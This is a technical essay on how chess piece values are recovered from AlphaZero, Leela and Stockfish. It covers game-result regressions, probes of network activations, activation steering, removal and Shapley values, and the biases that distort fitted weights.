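Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their values as a "gold standard". Piece values in classical chess vary with the position and the stage of the game. AlphaZero's games are also less varied than human games. They last longer too, partly because training gave AlphaZero no incentive to win quickly. In Self-capture chess it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly when it was already winning. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that the ten engines were about equally strong. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* describes the values only as a help for new players trying to make sense of exchanges.

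*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* gives one argument that its values for the new rule sets are roughly right. The same method, applied to classical chess, gave values close to 3-3-5-9 and to Kaufman's 3.25-3.25-5-9.75, so the paper concludes that the other estimates are "likely to be approximately correct as well".

Classical chess serves as a test of the method because humans already have piece values for it. If the method reproduces those values, it is then used on games whose piece values are unknown. This test assumes that the human values are correct. If the method had given 7 for the queen in classical chess, people would naturally have concluded that something was wrong with it.

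The same comparison with human piece values cannot both test the method and show how AlphaZero's values differ, because the second use assumes that the method is correct. The rook's value of 5.63, for example, is 0.63 higher than in either of the scales that Tomašev and colleagues use for comparison, and it lies outside the range of 4.5 to 5.5 that they give for human systems in general. The gap could be an error of about 13% in the method, which they were willing to accept, or a real difference in how AlphaZero values rooks, which would be the most interesting result in the row. Someone who takes the knight's 3.05 as proof that the method works and the rook's 5.63 as a discovery about rooks could not tell if the method were wrong about rooks. Separating the two possibilities takes other evidence, such as margins of error or a second method.

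The method may be off by 13%, but it is still accurate enough to detect the largest differences in the table. The knight is worth 26% fewer pawns in Torpedo than in classical chess, and 41% fewer in Pawn-sideways. The drop from 3.05 to 2.97 when castling is banned is too small to show that knights lose value under that rule. The argument also assumes that the method's errors are no worse under the new rules than in classical chess, which a test on classical chess cannot establish.

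AlphaZero's play in Pawn-sideways provides some evidence for the piece values estimated for that variant. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero frequently exchanged a knight or a bishop for two pawns, which would normally be a bad trade in classical chess. The estimates put a knight at 1.80 pawns and a bishop at 1.98, which makes the trade slightly favourable. They call this observation anecdotal and do not report how many such trades occurred. But AlphaZero chose these trades, whereas the estimates come from the results of its games, so the agreement provides some support that the comparison with classical chess cannot.

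## What does the network's own evaluation say about pieces?

AlphaZero's well-known piece values come from a formula fitted to the results of its games. To find out how its network rates the pieces, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to v, the output of the value head. The weights settled close to the conventional values after about 128,000 training steps, an eighth of the full run. The researchers could also calculate the material on the board from the network's internal layers with a simple formula, but this does not show that the network uses that information.

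### Fitting the formula to v

The surrogate model is again tanh(w·d + b), with b for the constant. The fit minimises

average of |v − tanh(w·d + b)|

over 100,000 positions, and the researchers kept another 30,000 for testing. They used only positions in which the two sides had different numbers of at least one type of piece. They repeated the fit for a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Search plays no part, because v is the network's immediate output for each position.

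The positions appear to come from games between people. For the rest of their study, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, a large collection of human games, then removed duplicate positions and sampled from the rest. They say they removed duplicates from the value-head positions in the same way, but do not name the source of those positions.

Using the same positions for every checkpoint makes the checkpoints comparable, since any change in the regression weights must come from the network. If the positions had come from each checkpoint's own games, the weights could also have changed because stronger networks reach different positions. However, the fixed set includes positions that the network might never have reached itself, which makes the results harder to compare with those of Tomašev and colleagues, who used positions from AlphaZero's own games.

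### Why the measure of error matters

Tomašev and colleagues minimised squared error. McGrath and colleagues chose absolute error because they found that squared error "systematically underestimated piece weights". They do not explain why, but unfinished exchanges are a likely reason.

Take ten invented positions in which the player to move is exactly a queen behind. In seven of them the queen is gone for good, and v is −0.97. In the other three the opponent has just captured in a queen trade and the player is about to recapture, so v is 0. The forecast with the smallest absolute error is the median, −0.97, while the one with the smallest squared error is the average, −0.68. If the constant is zero and the pawn's weight is 0.245, the queen's value changes as follows:

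| Measure of error | Best forecast | Queen's weight | Queen in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | −0.97 | 2.09 | 8.5 |
| Squared | −0.68 | 0.83 | 3.4 |

The three unfinished trades pull the average towards zero, and no other position can offset them because v cannot go below −1. They do not affect the median as long as they are a minority. If more than half of the positions were unfinished trades, minimizing absolute error would also fail, giving the queen a value of zero.

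Absolute error would not have worked for outcome regression, where every result is −1, 0 or 1. In the earlier example, most games with an extra pawn ended in a draw, so fitting the median result would give the pawn a weight of zero. Most games with an extra rook ended in a win, so the rook would need an infinite weight. The two studies differ in their target, their measure of error and probably their source of positions, and any of these could explain a gap between their values.

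The word "underestimated" also implies a standard, which McGrath and colleagues do not state. They may have noticed that the fitted forecasts were too close to zero for most positions, which would be a good reason to change the measure. If they instead meant that the weights were lower than the usual piece values, they chose the method partly because it gave familiar answers, and its agreement with the human scale would be weaker evidence.

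In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues chart the weights, divided by the pawn's, against training time, with 95% confidence intervals based on three separate training runs. They describe the final values as close to those of conventional analysis but do not give the numbers in the text. The chart is good evidence that the network's evaluation broadly resembles the human scale, and it includes the margins of error that the outcome regression lacked. It is less useful for checking a particular number, such as the rook's 5.63.

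### Material comes first

McGrath and colleagues also fitted v to six terms from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function: material, imbalance (an adjustment for particular combinations of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation, so that its weight shows the effect of a typical difference in that term. Stockfish's material term already contains piece values set by its developers, so this regression cannot recover them, but it does show when material starts to predict v.

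In the 2021 version of the study, material begins to affect AlphaZero's evaluation at 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. The journal version tests the weights across the three training runs and detects some of them earlier in training. The table lists its training steps alongside changes in AlphaZero's play.

| Training steps | Weights fitted to v | AlphaZero's play |
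|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first differ reliably from zero | Opening moves are still close to random |
| 8,000–16,000 | King safety, threats and mobility become detectable | At 16,000, it loses material in bad exchanges |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to rise substantially | It beats the 16,000-step version in all 100 games |
| 64,000 | They continue to develop | It wins 79, draws 20 and loses 1 against the 32,000-step version |
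| 128,000 | Piece values approach the conventional ones | It is better at telling which attacks will succeed |

The remarks about exchanges and attacks come from Kramnik, who looked at 100 games from each pairing before seeing any of the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. From 32,000 to 64,000, he thought the main improvement was in king safety. This order, with material learned before king safety, agrees with the regression.

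Kramnik was satisfied with AlphaZero's handling of material at 32,000 training steps, but the piece values approach the human scale only at around 128,000. This may be because he was judging games, in which AlphaZero also searches, while the regression examines v alone. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) found that, in an AlphaZero system for the board game Hex, the search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. A program can also make sensible exchanges with piece values that are somewhat off. Smith's learning program beat the standard 1-3-3-5-9 values while counting a knight as only 2.14 pawns.

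It makes sense that v learned the value of material early. An extra queen helps even a weak player, as long as they can sometimes turn it into a win. A weakened king does little harm until the opponent can attack it, so king safety probably had little effect on the results of the first training games, which v was learning to predict.

### Reading material from the layers

The regression on v treats the network as a box with a position going in and a number coming out. To look inside, McGrath and colleagues used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a concept from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers produce. A concept here is any function that turns a position into a number, such as the difference in pawns. For each concept they fitted

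g = w·z + b

where z holds the 16,384 activations after one layer. They chose w and b to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty makes the probe sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero and it relies on a small part of the layer. Without such a limit, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in its training data.

Each probe's score is its r² on new positions, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. An r² of 0.75 means the squared errors are a quarter of what guessing the average would give. The probes for Stockfish 8's total evaluation exceeded 0.75 after 10 layers in networks with at least 64,000 steps of training.

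Two controls help to interpret the scores. A probe trained directly on the network's input shows how much of a concept can be read from the board alone. A probe trained to predict random numbers tests whether the method finds patterns where there are none, and it scored zero everywhere. The researchers drew a "what-when-where plot" for each concept, showing the score at every checkpoint and layer.

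The simplest material concept is a count of the pieces. The probes could predict either side's count from any layer at any stage of training, and even from the input. They could predict the difference between the two counts only after training, and predicted it better from deeper layers. This seems odd, because the difference is just one count minus the other.

The penalty probably explains it. On the 1-3-3-5-9 scale, each side starts with 39 points, and both totals fall as players exchange pieces. An error of one point is small for a total of 30 but large for the difference between the sides, which is often only one or two points. To estimate the difference accurately, a probe has to add up pieces from all over the board, and the penalty discourages it from using that many inputs.

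The network's input already contains all the information about material, so the probe's score must rise because later layers make that information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues conclude that these layers encode the material difference compactly, and that the probe reads this encoding instead of counting pieces square by square. This is their most direct evidence that AlphaZero's network computes something like a material balance.

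### Where Stockfish's material terms fade

Stockfish 8's material score starts from piece values but also includes adjustments that depend on the position. In well-trained networks, the probes predict this score best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. The same is true of the imbalance term, which also contributes almost nothing to predicting v.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses these quantities in intermediate steps and then discards them, or encodes them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. They also mention that, according to an earlier analysis of its games, AlphaZero treats material imbalances differently from Stockfish. The network does not seem to discard material, since the plain material difference becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Instead, its agreement with Stockfish's adjustments may weaken. If so, AlphaZero and Stockfish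 could give rooks similar values on average but value a particular rook differently.

The value head does not need a separate record of material in the last layer. A player might have v = 0.3 because of an extra pawn or because of an attack with level material. The final layers have to produce 0.3 in both cases, but they don't have to preserve whether it came from the pawn or the attack.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline in a chess transformer (a network of the type used in language models). Its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers matched them less closely. The decline doesn't apply to every concept related to material. In a review of AlphaZero's what-when-where plots, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that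 the bishop pair shows up most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers. In the value-head regression, any value the network gives the pair goes mostly into the bishop's weight.

Unlike a count of pieces, v can also reflect a capture that is about to happen, as the probes' largest errors show. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions in which a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest from the actual score. In 12 of them, the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave a pending capture to the quiescence search, but AlphaZero has no such routine, so its network has to take some account of the next move. This fits the explanation of why squared error gave low piece weights, since v can reflect a recapture that the material difference leaves out.

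### Readable does not mean used

A rook's weight in the value-head regression shows how v tends to change with an extra rook. It doesn't show that the network stores a value for rooks, or even counts them. A player with an extra rook usually has more possible moves and makes more threats. If the network computed only moves and threats, the regression would still give the rook a positive weight.

Probes have a related weakness, since one that predicts material well may be detecting some other quantity that rises and falls with it. Testing on new positions does not solve this, because the two quantities usually go together there too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their results as correlations.

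Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether probes can be used to identify which concepts are important to Stockfish's network. They trained versions of the network on data that excluded every position with a certain feature, such as only one side having a queen or a pair of bishops. They then played the resulting engines against each other to measure how much strength each omission removed. For comparison, they included a feature that should be irrelevant, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They concluded that the accuracy of a linear probe is a "somewhat unreliable" guide to a concept's importance. Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, describes probe accuracy and importance as "only moderately correlated".

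In the same experiments, Pálsson and Björnsson used a value regression to check that hiding a feature had not damaged the network more than intended. They fitted a weighted sum of the five material differences to the network's evaluation, without an S-shaped curve, and divided the queen's weight by the pawn's. A change in this ratio would show that the network's evaluations had changed, whether or not the network stores a value for the queen.

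Stockfish's design is another reason not to expect a single stored value for each piece. After a shared first layer, the network in that study splits into eight subnetworks, and the number of pieces on the board determines which one it uses. With 29 to 32 pieces it uses one subnetwork, and a capture that leaves 28 switches it to another. Each subnetwork can assign a rook a different value, and a single regression over all positions averages across them.

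### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing that quantity and seeing how the output changes. But changing the board, for example by removing a piece, also changes much else. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen shielding its king from attack. Moving the queen out of an enemy piece's reach leaves the king in check, so researchers can't change only whether the queen can be captured.

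Researchers could instead leave the board alone and change the activations. They would find the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to an extra rook, shift the activations in that direction, and let the remaining layers compute v. With the invented weights used earlier, where a rook counted 1.00, v in a level position should rise from 0 to about 0.76. A rise of roughly that size would mean that the network uses the quantity the probe found, while no change would mean that the quantity is readable but probably unused at that point. McGrath and colleagues warn that such a change might produce activations unlike any the network normally computes, so a strange result would be hard to interpret.

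Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, intervened in this way on Leela Chess Zero, though their main results concern safe play rather than material. They studied puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favoured the winning move but its final output chose another. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice or another forcing sequence, and the network usually chose a quieter move. The researchers suspected that the late layers gave too much weight to safe play. They calculated the direction in the activations that made the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way.

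With this change at layer 13 of 15, the network solved 92.4% of a general set of puzzles, up from 88.6%. It also solved 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 puzzles whose solutions had appeared in the intermediate layers but not in the output. Pushing in random directions had much less effect. This is evidence that the weight the network gives to safety affects its choice of moves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

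One of their examples does involve material. In a puzzle that White wins by sacrificing a knight, the early layers favour captures, later layers favour checks, and only the final output favours the sacrifice. In that position at least, a preference for winning material appears early in the network and later layers override it.

Their results also limit what we can learn about play from piece values fitted to v. In the separate set of puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The policy head, which proposes moves, did not rank the winning move first in any of the puzzles. Yet in 97% of them, the value head rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the policy head's top move. Judging the network by its policy head's moves could therefore lead us to underestimate how highly its value head rates sacrifices.

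## What happens if pieces are removed instead?

Removing a piece creates a material imbalance directly, whereas regressions depend on the imbalances that happen to arise in games. Researchers using this method with Stockfish got fairly ordinary values for the knight and bishop, around three pawns, but only 3.6 to 3.8 pawns for the rook and about five for the queen. Nobody has fully explained these low values, but part of the reason is probably that a player who has lost a rook is already close to losing the game, so losing a queen instead can't make the result much worse.

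### Removal values and Shapley values

The removal value of piece x in position P is

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is the engine's evaluation from the point of view of the side that owns the piece. This number depends heavily on what else is on the board. If two pieces can do the same job, removing either one costs nothing, and both get a value of zero.

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, deals with this by looking at every subset of the other pieces:

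φ(x) = sum over all S of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [E(S with x) − E(S)]

Here n is the number of pieces on the board apart from the kings, S is any set of those pieces that does not include x, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. E(S) is the evaluation when only the kings and the pieces in S are on the board. The factorials make the Shapley value an average over all possible orders of adding the pieces, one at a time, to a board with only the two kings. For each order, the value averaged is the change in evaluation when x is added.

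Suppose White has a rook, a bishop and a knight against a lone king. A rook can force checkmate without help, and so can a bishop and knight together, but a single bishop or knight cannot. Count a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. White is winning with all three pieces, and still winning after losing any one of them, so all three removal values are zero. The Shapley values depend on which piece turns the draw into a win:

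| Order in which the pieces arrive | Piece that makes it a win |
|---|---|
| Rook, bishop, knight | Rook |
| Rook, knight, bishop | Rook |
| Bishop, rook, knight | Rook |
| Knight, rook, bishop | Rook |
| Bishop, knight, rook | Knight |
| Knight, bishop, rook | Bishop |

The change is worth 0.5 each time. The rook causes it in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.33, while the bishop and the knight get 0.08 each. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full position and the bare kings, which is 0.5 here. The removal values in this example add up to 0 instead. If White had only the bishop and the knight, they would add up to 1, because losing either piece would turn the win into a draw.

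*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) calculates Shapley values for individual positions, mostly with Stockfish 17.1. Spinnato first used a logistic curve to convert each evaluation into White's probability of winning, with 0.5 for a position containing only the kings. Testing every subset of pieces soon becomes impractical because each additional piece doubles the number of subsets. Fourteen pieces have 16,384 subsets, which Spinnato considers about the limit, and the 30 pieces other than kings in the starting position have more than a billion. The program therefore examined a sample of at most 10,000 altered boards per position, and Stockfish had a tenth of a second for each.

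In one position, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributed 0.32 to Black's side, while White's more active rook contributed 0.56 to White's. Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines evaluated the position as better for White, but Stockfish valued White's rook on f6 much more highly than Black's queen on h8, while Leela valued the two about equally.

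This is only one position, so it doesn't show that the engines differ about rooks and queens in general. Most of the boards used to calculate a Shapley value lack many of the original pieces, so the engines might agree about the actual position but differ about those boards. Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the change that removing the piece would cause. Tang and colleagues define a piece's value as that change, but they credit Spinnato with the definition.

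### Twelve million removals

Tang and colleagues took 533,540 positions from 7,656 slow games that grandmasters played in 2023. They removed each piece except the kings in turn and had Stockfish 17 evaluate the position with and without it, searching to a nominal depth of 20 half-moves. This produced 12,263,049 removal values. For each type of piece they took the median for White and for Black, and averaged the two:

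| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median removal value, in centipawns | 154 | 505 | 543 | 579 | 790 |
| Divided by the pawn's | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The values of the minor pieces are close to those human players use, but the rook is worth barely more than a bishop, and the queen is worth less than two knights.

These medians leave out a lot of variation. Tang and colleagues' simpler model, which receives only a piece's type, colour and square, had an average error of 78 centipawns, about half the value of a pawn. Their larger model also receives the rest of the board, but its average error was still 65. Some removal values are enormous because removing the piece allows a forced checkmate. About 1.6% of removal values were more than five times the piece's standard value, which is a good reason to prefer the median to the mean.

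A removal value can also be negative. Siderite's *The REAL value of chess pieces* describes a browser tool that calculates removal values with Stockfish 16.1. In one puzzle, Black is losing badly but would draw without a certain pawn, because it gets in the way of Black's own defence. In a common opening position, the tool gave White's h-pawn a value of zero.

Sobczyk added the removal values to the output of Stockfish's *eval* command, which prints a breakdown of the current evaluation. The code in *nnue misc* computed them from the network's evaluation, without any search. In Sobczyk's example position, White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's 5.04, and Black's pawn on h4 was worth 1.17 pawns to White. sscg13 (2026) removed the feature in *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510*, so current versions of Stockfish no longer print these values.

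### Why rooks and queens might shrink

Tang and colleagues suspect the low values come from Stockfish now tying its evaluations to the chance of winning. They suggest that once a player has lost a knight or a bishop, losing more material changes the expected result less and less, so removal undervalues the larger pieces.

The arithmetic behind this idea is easy to check. Suppose the true weights are 1, 3, 5 and 9, each multiplied by 0.2, and that tanh turns them into expected results. Removing each piece from a level position then has the following effect:

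| | Pawn | Knight or bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Multiplied by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Change in expected result | 0.197 | 0.537 | 0.762 | 0.947 |
| Divided by the pawn's | 1 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The queen still has nine times the weight of a pawn, but its removal value is only 4.8 times the pawn's. This effect, called saturation, occurs because the expected result cannot fall below −1, and losing a rook already takes it most of the way there. A regression that includes the link function avoids saturation because it compares the weights before tanh flattens them.

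The amount of saturation depends on the scale. With a multiplier of 0.05, the ratios would be 1, 3.0, 4.9 and 8.4, close to the true ones. A pawn then changes the result so little that even a queen stays on the steep part of the curve.

This would affect removal values calculated from AlphaZero's v, which is the expected result of the game. Stockfish's centipawns are different because the convention that VandeVondele introduced only rescales an internal score, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ratio between a queen and a pawn. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, updated the scale by lowering the divisor from 385 to 304, so a position that used to get 78 centipawns now gets about 100.

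The divisor depends slightly on how much material is on the board. With the coefficients in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), it stays between 376 and 380 for every amount of material the formula covers, which is far too little variation to halve the value of a queen.

Stockfish calculates probabilities of winning, drawing and losing only after it has evaluated the position. Its *WDL model* converts the evaluation into probabilities with an S-shaped curve. If Tang and colleagues had measured those probabilities, the values of the larger pieces would have shrunk much further. With the 2025 coefficients, a player who is behind by 154 centipawns, the median value of a pawn, loses about 94% of the time against an equally strong opponent, and a player who is behind by a knight loses practically always. On that scale, knights, bishops, rooks and queens would all be worth about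 1.06 pawns.

So the conversion to centipawns does not explain the low values, and the shrinkage must already be in the internal score. One likely cause is how programmers train evaluation networks. In *Sigmoid scale in neural network training question*, a forum thread, the programmer Alvin Peng explains that training usually passes scores through an S-shaped curve, which turns a completely winning score such as 1,000 centipawns into a number close to 1. A score of 1,500 comes out almost the same. Learning to distinguish a winning position from an even more winning one therefore does very little to reduce the network's training error.

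If this is right, Tang and colleagues identified the correct mechanism but are mistaken about where it operates. A useful test would be to repeat the removals with an old version of Stockfish that still used a handwritten evaluation. Its piece values came from a table, so the queen's value should shrink much less.

Modelling saturation with an S-shaped curve, as in the table above, lowers the knight from 3 pawns to 2.7, but Tang and colleagues found 3.29. The stage of the game may explain the difference. Their positions contain 1.6 queens on average, and Kaufman's simplified scale for positions with queens is 1-4-4-6-11. Multiplying those values by 0.2 and applying tanh gives 1, 3.4, 3.4, 4.2 and 4.9 pawns. These values are closer to their figures than those the curve gives for 1-3-3-5-9, although the rook is still too high.

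### Games that start with pieces missing

The removal method can also use game results instead of engine evaluations. Pav had Stockfish 17.1 play 461,000 games against itself. In 171,000 of them both sides started with all their pieces, and in the rest one side started with one or more pieces missing. The engine played at reduced strength, with nominal ratings of 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, and searched at most seven half-moves deep.

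Pav fitted a logistic curve to the results, with terms for the material difference, the engine settings and the advantage of moving first. The weights are in Elo points, the units of the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Pav also ran 4.9 million games of Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game.

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
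|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess, Elo points | 93 | 250 | 274 | 333 | 460 |
| Divided by the pawn's | 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Chess960, divided by the pawn's | 1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

These ratios are similar to those of Tang and colleagues, but the explanation cannot be quite the same. Pav's regression includes the link function, so it should already have corrected for the saturation. If a queen were worth nine pawns, the regression should have given it about 837 points. Pav found the low values surprising and did not explain them.

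A lead of 460 points predicts a score of 93%, and a lead of 837 points predicts 99%, so the difference in results is small. If the side with an extra queen won slightly fewer games than expected, the queen's fitted value would fall by almost half. Weakened engines that look only seven half-moves ahead might well make enough mistakes to cause this.

Nobody has tested this hypothesis, but a rough calculation shows that it could work. If the true values are 1-3-3-5-9, with a pawn worth 106 points, and errors turn 12% of games into coin tosses, a queen's true value of 954 points would produce a score of 93.6% instead of 99.6%. That score corresponds to a lead of only 467 points. The pawn would come out at 93 points, the knight and bishop at 262 each and the rook at 382, giving ratios of 1, 2.8, 2.8, 4.1 and 5.0. The queen's value is about right, but the rook's is still almost 50 points higher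 than in Pav's results, so something else must be lowering the rook's value there.

Handicap games against people give some support to this explanation. The developers of Leela run an account on Lichess that plays with pieces missing, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* gives approximate values for judging how hard each handicap is. A queen counts 9.0, a rook 4.6, a pair of bishops 7.0 and a knight 3.0, with each point worth about 70 Elo. In Elo points, these values compare with Pav's as follows:

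| Elo points | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pav's games between weakened engines | 250 | 274 | 333 | 460 |
| 1-3-3-5-9 with 12% coin tosses | 262 | 262 | 382 | 467 |
| Leela's handicaps | 210 | 245 (half of a pair) | 322 | 630 |

The two sets of values nearly agree on the rook, but Leela's queen is worth 170 points more. Leela is much stronger than its human opponents, so it can have a close game even without a queen. When both sides have a fair chance of winning, an occasional blunder affects the estimate much less than when one side should win 99% of the time. However, the developers do not explain how they got their values and describe them only as approximate.

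Pav's own data contain some evidence against the hypothesis. In more than half of the 461,000 games, the two engines had different strength settings. In some of those games, the extra queen should have made up for weaker play, making the games closer and the distortion from errors smaller. Yet when Pav used only the games between equal engines, the queen's estimated value was 455 points, almost the same as the 460 from all the games. A weak engine may also make poor use of its extra queen, which would cancel out the effect. Running the experiment with stronger engines and a deeper search would help settle the question.

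Using the pawn as the reference piece is a problem here too, since all the ratios depend on its value. Pav also estimated a separate value for each piece in the starting position. The pawns in front of the king and queen were worth more than those in front of the knights and bishops, and the pawns at the edge of the board were worth the least. Removing a pawn also opens lines for the pieces behind it. Tang and colleagues describe an opening position in which White's two edge pawns have unusually low values, because without them the rooks could attack at once. Leela's developers decided not to remove pawns, partly because removing one speeds up the development of the other pieces and so reduces the handicap.

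### Unfamiliar and illegal positions

Removing a piece sometimes creates an illegal position. In a game from the 2023 world championship, a black rook on g6 was shielding its king on h7 from a white piece on e4, with White to move. Without the rook, Black's king would be in check on White's turn, which the rules do not allow. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine may crash if it receives an illegal position.

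Tang and colleagues skipped such pieces. Skipping them, along with failures caused by running Stockfish on several processor cores, left about 1% of the removal values missing. They did not check whether this biased their results. Pieces that shield a king from check can be very important, so the missing values are probably not typical. But 1% is too little to move a median much, and it could not account for the low values of the rook and queen. The problem can be more serious in a single position, as when Siderite's tool gave a bishop a nonsensical value because removing it made the position invalid.

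Shapley values run into this problem more often because they require boards with many different combinations of missing pieces. When a board was illegal, Spinnato's program gave the move to the other side. If the board was still illegal, for example because both kings were in check, the program scored it 0.5, the value of a draw. This lets the calculation continue, but the default score doesn't depend on the position. Suppose a rook prevents an immediate loss in a level position, and the board without it gets the default score. Both boards then score 0.5, so the rook appears to contribute nothing in that comparison.

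Legal positions can also cause trouble if the network never saw anything like them in training. When Leela's developers first tried handicap games with ordinary networks, the quality of play fell quickly as they removed more material. Missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence", as the developers put it, and neglected the weaknesses that their absence created in its pawn structure.

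This is a problem for anyone using removal to measure how much a network values a bishop. If the network evaluates the board partly as though the bishop were still there, the evaluation drops too little and the removal value comes out too low. A search helps because playing out moves can reveal the consequences of the missing piece, and Tang and colleagues used a fairly deep one. Stockfish's old *eval* command evaluated the position without searching. Game results are more reliable still because a win counts regardless of the network's evaluation, although an engine that misjudges the position will also play the handicapped side worse than necessary.

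Leela Chess Zero's developers solved the problem for their own purposes by training a network for handicap games. It plays better with several pieces missing, and its evaluations reflect the difficulties of such positions more accurately. The developers also restricted the handicaps. Leela can start without both bishops but not without just one, because a single missing bishop leaves an unrealistic imbalance between light and dark squares long after the opening. The new network still works only on the kind of games it was trained on. White was the stronger player in all of them, so when Leela gives a handicap as Black, the program has to swap the colours before the network evaluates the board.

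## What distorts the recovered weights?

A fitted piece weight is the average difference in results, or in evaluations, between positions with the extra piece and positions without it. This difference equals the piece's value only if the positions are otherwise alike, and in real games they rarely are. A player who is a pawn behind has often sacrificed it, a player who is a queen ahead may be about to lose that advantage, and the player with more pieces is often the stronger player.

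The best evidence on how much this distorts the weights comes from Pav, who fitted piece weights to about four million games between people on Lichess. Most of the same problems affect self-play, because engines also choose which material imbalances to enter.

### Material given up for something in return

Tomašev and colleagues note that players sacrifice material either for a concrete tactical reason, such as a mating attack, or for a lasting improvement in their position. The positional advantages of the side that is behind in material are called compensation. Kaufman cites a 1994 game in which Garry Kasparov gave up a rook for a knight against Alexei Shirov, purely for positional reasons, and won. A regression on piece counts leaves out compensation and includes the game only as a win for the side with the knight over the side with the rook, which lowers the rook's weight.

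The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. Let m be a player's lead in material, q the player's positional advantage and y the result, with

y = βm + γq + e

where β and γ are the true weights and e is chance, unrelated to m. A researcher who leaves out q and fits a straight line to m alone gets the slope

b = cov(m, y) / var(m)

The covariance, cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and var is the variance. Substituting the formula for y gives

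b = β + γδ, with δ = cov(m, q) / var(m)

Here δ is the average change in positional advantage that goes with one more unit of material. If players give up material only in return for positional advantage, δ is negative and the fitted weight is too low.

Suppose an extra pawn is truly worth 1 and positional advantages are also measured in pawns, so that γ is 1. Suppose also that a player is a pawn ahead in ten positions. In four of them the opponent lost the pawn for nothing, so q is 0. In the other six the opponent sacrificed it for positional advantages worth a pawn, so q is −1. The average of q is therefore −0.6, and by symmetry it is +0.6 for players who are a pawn behind. This makes δ −0.6 and the fitted weight 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, instead of the true value of 1.

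The formula is exact for a straight line and a good guide for an S-shaped link function as long as the sums are small. With several piece types, each has its own δ. If compensation returned the same share of every piece's value, all the weights would shrink together and the ratios would survive. The ratios shift when the shares differ, as in these invented cases, where the true values are 1, 3, 5 and 9:

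| Share of the value returned as compensation | Fitted weights (pawn, knight, rook, queen) | Divided by the pawn's |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every piece | 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 3.6 | 1, 3, 5, 9 |
| Pawn 60%, knight 30%, rook 20%, queen 10% | 0.4, 2.1, 4.0, 8.1 | 1, 5.3, 10, 20.3 |
| Rook 30%, all others 10% | 0.9, 2.7, 3.5, 8.1 | 1, 3, 3.9, 9 |

Compensation for pawns therefore makes every other piece look too valuable, while compensation for rooks affects only the rook. When Medvedev presented the regression from *Piece weights with regression analysis (in Russian)* to a forum of chess programmers, a member called kbhearn raised a third possibility, that the regression undervalues knights and bishops because strong players usually trade one for two or three pawns only when they also get a better position. That would fit the knight's value of 2.13 pawns in Magnus Carlsen's games.

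The problem remains when piece values are fitted to engine evaluations instead of game results. *Using least squares to estimate the value of the pieces*, by the Lichess user felipehb, fitted piece counts to engine evaluations of Lichess games, leaving out positions where a piece had just been captured. The fit gave 2.4 pawns for the knight, 2.7 for the bishop, 3.9 for the rook and 6.8 for the queen. felipehb suspected that sacrifices of a rook for a knight distorted the values, because positions where a player has made that trade without compensation may be rare. The formula also had no link function, so positions with very large evaluations may have had too much influence.

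The bias can also go the other way. In the raw numbers from that experiment, each extra pawn went with an evaluation 2.39 pawns higher. It seems that in ordinary online games, a player who is a pawn ahead tends to have other advantages too, perhaps because people often lose pawns by accident in positions that are already bad. In that case δ is positive and the weight is too high. Compensation should matter more when the players are stronger and more careful, so it is a greater concern for AlphaZero's games than for those of club players.

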